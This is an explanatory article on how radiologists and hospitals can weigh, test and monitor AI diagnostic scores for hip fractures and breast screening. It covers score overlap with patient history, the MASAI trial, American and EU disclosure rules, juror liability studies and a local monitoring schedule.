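Shortcuts that stop working are harder to guard against. Suppose a tool has learned to give high scores to images from the emergency department's old scanner, and the hospital then replaces that scanner. Fractures imaged on the new one get low scores, and the tool clears them as routine. A radiologist still sees these images if the tool only advises, but if it decides alone, the hospital may not notice the problem until patients come back still unable to walk.

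Dividing the cases also doesn't prevent double counting. The emergency doctor still has to combine the automated report with the patient's history, and may count age twice without having studied the film.

### Results from a screening programme

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a mixed arrangement in routine breast screening. Under the usual practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the tool sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. The tool also marked suspicious areas for the readers.

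The main question was how many women had an interval cancer, meaning one found between screenings. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the standard screening group. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI.

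HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed, as intended, that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but it did not establish the 12% reduction that some news reports describe.

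Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, although some might never have caused harm.

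The trial did not examine which patient or process variables the score depended on. It assigned women at random, so the comparison is fair even if the tool relied partly on such variables. The gain in sensitivity was similar across ages and levels of breast density, which suggests that the tool did more than pick out older women or dense breasts. The trial provides less evidence about whether the tool relied on differences between scanners. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology AI company and took no part in the trial, told the news agency PTI that the Swedish programme had standardised equipment and experienced radiologists. In such a programme, a tool that relies on scanner differences has little chance to gain or lose accuracy from them.

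Double counting was also less of a danger than in an emergency department. Most women who attend screening have no symptoms, and no doctor has written a request form about a suspected cancer, so there is little clinical history for the score to duplicate. MASAI's success is good evidence for sorting mammograms, but weaker evidence for showing a hip fracture score to a radiologist who knows that the patient fell. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger trial has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. That may be enough to compare results between scanners if the researchers record which scanners the clinics used.

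### What to do when the score disagrees

For a radiologist who has to make the decision, a recorded first reading followed by the score is the most practical arrangement, because it makes disagreements visible and leaves a number to correct. A disagreement matters if the score, taken at face value, would change what happens to the patient. The radiologist can then take four steps:

1. Look at the image again, especially at any area the tool has marked.
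2. Ask which facts already included in the first estimate could have produced the score.
3. Apply the discount that the hospital's tests support, or the range of possible discounts if there are no tests.
4. Compare the resulting probability with the threshold for action.

The threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In the decision rule that Agarwal and colleagues use, a doctor should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The examples below assume a 20% threshold for further imaging, or odds of 1 to 4, which treats a missed hip fracture as four times as bad as an unnecessary scan. A hospital with few scanner slots might choose a higher threshold.

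Suppose a 70-year-old man fell yesterday and now limps. After examining him, the emergency doctor puts the probability of a hip fracture at 50%. The radiologist sees no fracture on the X-ray. If radiologists call the film normal in 10% of patients with a fracture and 90% of those without, this reading lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:9, or a probability of 10%. The radiologist writes down this estimate and then opens the score. The tool has flagged the hip, and the published likelihood ratio for a flag is 5.

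The radiologist looks again at the femoral neck. If a faint line is visible after all, the radiologist should revise the reading because of the line and not also multiply by 5, since the tool may have detected that same line. If there is still nothing to see, the flag is slightly weaker evidence than before, because a second look would have revealed some of the fractures that cause true flags.

The radiologist should next ask what else could explain the flag. The man is 70 and has fallen, and the hospital's tests show that the score depends on age and signs of a fall. Suppose that, among patients who fell and whose films looked normal, the tool flagged 60% of those with a fracture and 30% of those without. The conditional likelihood ratio is then 2.

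With the published ratio, the odds would be 5:9, or 36%, and the man would have an MRI scan. With the discounted ratio, they are 2:9, or 18%, just below the threshold, so the discount changes the decision. It doesn't always: the partly overlapping tool in the earlier example still raised a patient's risk from 13% to 22%.

A result of 18% is too close to 20% to settle the matter. If the true ratio is between 1.5 and 3, the probability is between 14% and 25%. The radiologist could phone the emergency doctor to ask whether the man's pain has worsened since the examination, or suggest another X-ray view. It is also sensible to record why the flag did or did not change the recommendation, especially because overruling a tool can create legal exposure.

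### When suspicion is already high

For the 84-year-old woman who can't put weight on her leg, the radiologist doesn't need to estimate a discount. Her probability before the score is about 27%, already above the 20% threshold, so the radiologist should request the MRI scan. The tool's mark may still help whoever reads the scan decide where to look.

### A low score against a worrying history

The disagreement would be more dangerous if the tool had not flagged her hip, because her doctors could trust the reassuring score, cancel the scan and send her home.

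Judging by the published figures, an answer other than YES looks very reassuring. In the study by Christensen and colleagues, Milvue gave such an answer for five of 191 patients with a fracture and 256 of 296 without one. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.03, which would reduce the woman's probability of a fracture from 27% to about 1%.

But that ratio probably comes mostly from visible fractures, and the woman's doctors are worried about one that the X-ray may not show. The tool and the radiologist depend on the same film, so both will miss a fracture that left no trace on it. A low score therefore partly repeats the normal reading, just as a flag can repeat the patient's age.

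The 31 patients in that study who went on to MRI are a better guide. Two of the five with a fracture and 21 of the 26 without one had no YES. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which lowers the woman's probability only to about 15%. Taken literally, that is still below the threshold and would count against the scan.

Five fractures are too few to justify that decision, however. For her probability to drop below 20%, the tool has to detect at least about 45% of the fractures in patients like her. It detected three of five, so the true share could be from about 15% to 95%. A hospital that wanted to cancel scans because of a low score would need far more cases. If the tool had flagged 20 of 30 such fractures, the lower limit would be about 47%. To find 30 fractures, the hospital would have to scan about 110 patients like the woman, regardless of their scores.

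Until someone has done that, her doctors should go ahead with the MRI. A low score could reasonably affect how soon she has it if several patients are waiting. The score should count for even less if she has an old implant or abnormal bone, because the tool may have been trained on few hips like hers.

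## Who must supply the information, and what to monitor

A radiologist can correct a score for overlap only if someone has found out what the score depends on. The tool's maker has many of the facts needed to find this out, and American and European rules require makers to disclose some of them. The hospital has to ask for the rest or run its own tests, and repeat those tests when its scanners or routines change.

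### What to ask the maker for

A hospital should ask for five things before it buys a tool:

1. The inputs. The maker should state whether the tool reads only the pixels or also the order, the patient's age or earlier reports.
2. The source of the training labels, such as surgical records, later scans or radiology reports.
3. The number of diseased and healthy patients from each site, department and scanner. A count of sites is not enough. BoneView's developers used X-rays from 22 departments, but that figure doesn't show whether most of the fractures came from emergency scanners.
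4. Results on matched test sets, including the detection and false-alarm rates.
5. Calibration by age group, sex, department and scanner, so that the radiologist knows whether a score of 80% means the same in a man of 50 as in a woman of 84.

### What American rules require

The closest match in American law is a rule on software that helps clinicians judge whether a lesion may be cancer. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the maker must describe the test methods, dataset and results in the labelling, and summarise analyses of the test cases by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment. AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2060* adds that the labelling must specify compatible scanners and imaging protocols. Fracture software comes under a separate section, 892.2090, so a hospital buying a hip tool should check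 the wording there.

Separate breakdowns by age and by scanner can't replace a test set matched on many variables at once, as the New York results showed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed fuller disclosure for AI-enabled devices generally. Its guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes an example model card (a short fact sheet about a model) and an example public device summary that contains one. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and would not be binding even when final. The FDA had put finishing it on the lower-priority list for that fiscal year.

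Some simpler programs face a stricter transparency condition than image software. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that American law exempts certain decision-support software from device regulation only if it describes its inputs, methods and limitations clearly enough for a clinician to review the basis of a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, so its makers don't have to meet that condition.

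Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* adds that a risk score can't qualify if it uses data without established relevance to the diagnosis. A program that calculated fracture risk from the scanner's serial number presumably wouldn't qualify. But an X-ray tool can pick up the same information even if no one lists the scanner as an input.

Makers of radiology software still need clearance before they sell it. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology tool from this review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. But a radiologist cannot tell from a tool's clearance how much its score overlaps with the request form.

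### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI-enabled medical devices that an outside body must assess under the device rules, and Taylor Wessing reports that the May 2026 agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, kept them in that group. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, with a grace period for systems already on the market. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal to take medical devices out of the high-risk group, which was unresolved in spring 2026.

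Article 13 of the Act requires makers to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limitations and measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance in particular groups of people and relevant facts about the training and test data. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output. The article doesn't mention automation neglect or double counting, so a hospital could train its staff to resist the tool's suggestions without teaching them how much a flag adds to the patient's history.

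Article 26 requires the hospital itself to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

### What no rule covers

The table compares the five requests with the American cancer-software rule, the AI Act and the information that the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main organisation of American radiologists, encourages makers to provide. The ACR's list comes from the version of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* submitted to its Council in 2026.

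| Information | American cancer-software rule | AI Act, Article 13 | ACR's request to makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Where appropriate | Yes |
| Source of training labels | No | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Sites and scanners | Test data and compatible equipment | Where appropriate | Summary of training and test data |
| Matched test results | No | No | No |
| Calibration by subgroup | Not specifically | Subgroup performance, where appropriate | Subgroup performance |

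Neither set of rules requires a maker to give the hospital matched test results, calibration by subgroup or patient counts for each scanner. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act also doesn't specifically require makers to tell users where the labels came from. This omission is particularly odd because Annex IV already requires makers to document their labelling procedures for the authorities.

A hospital can use the purchase contract to close some of these gaps. The contract could require the maker to supply the five items before payment and again with each major update. If the maker has no matched results, the contract can at least give the hospital the access to raw scores and permission to submit altered images that it needs to run its own tests.

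### What the American College of Radiology asks of departments

At its 2026 annual meeting, the American College of Radiology approved the practice parameter it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under this parameter, each practice should set up a governance group that includes an imaging physician, and keep an inventory of its tools and their versions. Before relying on a tool, the practice should test it on local images from various scanners, against limits agreed in advance. Afterwards, the practice should monitor accuracy, calibration and subgroup performance, and decide who may switch the tool off.

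The practice should also log when radiologists accept, reject or override an output. In what appears to be an earlier draft, the American College of Radiology treated tracking overrides as optional and left training data and subgroup results off the list of information that makers should provide.

These are recommendations, and the ACR warns against treating them as a legal standard of care. Its recognition programme for hospitals, ARCH-AI, relies on hospitals attesting that they have the right procedures, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. Recognition is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested a particular hip tool.

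Under the practice parameter, users should understand how the scanner, the imaging protocol and the patient's characteristics affect performance, but the ACR doesn't mention order priority, department or waiting time. This omission matters for overlap because a hospital could follow all the advice and never check the variables that predicted fractures best in New York. The governance group should add these variables to the local test.

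### How jurors judge an overruled flag

The ACR holds that the practice and the user ultimately bear responsibility and liability for care that involves AI. A radiologist who discounts a flag may therefore wonder how that decision would look in court.

Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,334 American adults acting as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used a tool and whether the tool had found the abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports these results:

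| What the tool did | Held the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something a tool correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no tool.

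A follow-up published in 2026 suggests that how a radiologist uses the tool also affects how jurors judge an error. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes nearly 300 mock jurors, split into two groups, who considered the same missed brain bleed, which caused irreversible damage. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The researchers did not test why opinions differed, but a second review may have looked like independent judgement. This also supports recording a first reading before opening the score.

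These experiments measured opinions about short written cases, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up can't predict real outcomes. The published comparisons all concern a missed abnormality, so they can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and sent a patient for an unnecessary operation.

### Whether fear gives the flag too much weight

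Fear of a lawsuit can change a decision even if the radiologist estimates the probability correctly. Suppose the prospect of having to defend overruling the algorithm's flag makes a missed hip fracture feel six times as bad as an unnecessary scan, instead of four times. The threshold for scanning then falls from 20% to about 14%. The 70-year-old man whose probability was 18% after the discount now gets a scan, although the evidence about his hip is the same.

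One extra scan may be harmless, but a policy of never overruling a flag would require many. In the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, scanning every flagged hip that looked normal would take up to 1,173 scans to find nine missed fractures, or about 130 scans per fracture.

Disclosing the tool's error rate may reduce this pressure. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, the share of participants who held the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the tool's flags were false, according to AZmed. The lower share is about the same as when the tool had also missed the bleed. If radiologists knew that a court would hear the error rate, they would have less reason to follow a flag they considered weak.

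This reply is promising but incomplete. The experiment studied jurors, so any effect on radiologists' own decisions is an inference. A false rate of 50% is a poor reason to ignore a flag without another look, because half of the flagged patients have a bleed. If a tool's flags were nearly always right, disclosing that could well make jurors harsher.

Which error rate the court hears also matters. The invented tools have a specificity of 88%, but 1,164 of the 1,344 flagged patients have no fracture, so 87% of flags are false. A juror who hears only the specificity might think that 88% of flags are correct. A hospital should state the share of false flags as a count, such as "of 100 patients this tool flags, about 87 have no fracture", and add the count for patients with a similar history and reading if it has one.

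### Why the weight of a score can change

A tool that relies on process variables can fail without any change to its software. Suppose it flags 20% of the X-rays from the old emergency scanner, partly because they come from that scanner. After the hospital replaces the scanner, the tool flags only eight of the first 100 X-rays. If the true rate were still 20%, eight or fewer flags would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. The hospital can therefore detect a change before any diagnoses are confirmed, but it needs diagnoses to find out whether the tool is now missing fractures.

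A new triage rule can do similar damage. For example, a tool might detect only signs of an urgent order, at a hospital where 60% of patients with a fracture and 12% of patients without a fracture have urgent orders. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the hospital starts treating all patients over 80 as urgent, and this raises the shares to 70% and 28%, the ratio drops to 2.5 and the tool flags 29% of all patients instead of 13%.

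Changes to the order form are harder to detect. Suppose the form never mentioned falls, and the hospital adds a box for them. Radiologists now know which patients fell, and for those patients they should give a flag from the partly overlapping tool a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of 5. Monitoring the tool's accuracy alone would not show that the ratio had changed, because the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

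A software update is the most obvious reason to test the algorithm again, but the hospital may not notice that one has happened. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that American makers can agree a plan for future changes with the FDA and then make those changes without a new application. The hospital should ask the maker for this plan and for notice of each new version.

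### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below assumes 10,000 hip X-rays a year, 300 of them with fractures, and a tool that flags 60% of fractures and 12% of intact hips. A smaller hospital would need longer intervals.

| How often | What to track | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly for two months after the launch or a major change, then monthly | Share of X-rays flagged, and share the tool could not process, by scanner, department and order priority | The monthly number of flags is outside about 93 to 131, or one scanner departs from its usual rate |
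| Monthly | Share of flags that radiologists overrule | The share rises or falls for three months in a row |
| Quarterly | False alarms among patients who fell and had no fracture | The rate is more than about six percentage points above the one in the local test |
| Quarterly | Later diagnoses after overruled flags, and in random samples of followed flags and unflagged patients | Any fracture that both the radiologist and the tool missed, or a cluster of errors in one group |
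| Yearly | Detection rate, calibration by age and scanner, the matched test, and the weight of the score alongside the reading and history | A result crosses a limit the hospital set in advance |

The number of flags is worth checking every month because the hospital expects about 112, and chance alone would usually keep the count within the range shown. One month is too short to judge the detection rate, because only about 25 patients a month have a fracture. If the tool finds 15 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 40% to 77%. After a year, with 180 of 300 found, the range narrows to about 54% to 65%.

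The changes in the next table call for a new test straight away.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New software version | Run both versions on the same stored X-rays with known diagnoses, and compare the scores and the errors at the threshold |
| New scanner or image-processing settings | Compare the scores of healthy patients before and after the change, then the errors on the new equipment |
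| New triage rule or patient route | Repeat the test matched on process variables |
| New order form | Re-estimate the weight of the score given the reading and history; if the tool reads the order, repeat the text swaps |
| New patient group, such as a trauma service | Check calibration and false alarms in that group |

Stored X-rays can reveal a change in the software but not a change in the hospital, because they all come from the old equipment. If a new scanner's scores look wrong in the first weeks, the person in charge should hide them until the department has enough confirmed cases to judge them.

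Many departments will want to use agreement with radiology reports in place of confirmed diagnoses. The American College of Radiology (ACR) does this on a large scale in its Assess-AI registry. According to the ACR, a language model extracts findings from the reports, and the registry compares them with the tool's output and with figures from other sites. This method is cheap and can reveal a sudden break in the tool's performance, but the ACR did not include hip fracture among the uses it listed in 2026.

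As in the initial test, agreement is a poor standard if radiologists saw the score before they wrote their reports. If they follow more flags because they fear lawsuits, agreement rises and the tool appears to improve. The falling rejection rate in the pulmonary embolism study was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

### What to record when the score is followed or overruled

For each flagged patient, and for a random sample of the others, the department should record:

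- the radiologist's probability before opening the score
- the score or flag, the software version and the scanner
- whether the radiologist found anything on a second look
- the discount applied and where it came from
- the final probability and the recommendation
- the eventual diagnosis and how the hospital established it

The radiologist can fill in most of this with a few clicks, and software can add the version and scanner. The department should record the flags that radiologists follow as carefully as the ones they overrule. If it checks only the overruled flags, it will find every fracture that a radiologist wrongly dismissed but none of the scans that a false flag caused. Everyone who sees the figures will then be more inclined to follow the tool.

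For the 70-year-old man, the entry might read, "The film was normal, and I estimated a 10% chance of fracture. The tool flagged the left hip. I looked again at the femoral neck and saw nothing. Among local patients with a fall and a normal film, the tool flags 60% of those with a fracture and 30% of those without, so I revised my estimate to 18%. I discussed this with the emergency doctor, who will re-examine him and request an MRI if the pain persists."

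The note shows that the radiologist looked twice and had a reason for the discount. If the man later turns out to have a fracture, the department can also use his case to update the 60% and 30%. The hospital's lawyers should decide which parts belong in the patient's record and which in a separate quality log, since the ACR notes that some states may require radiologists to report the tool's output.
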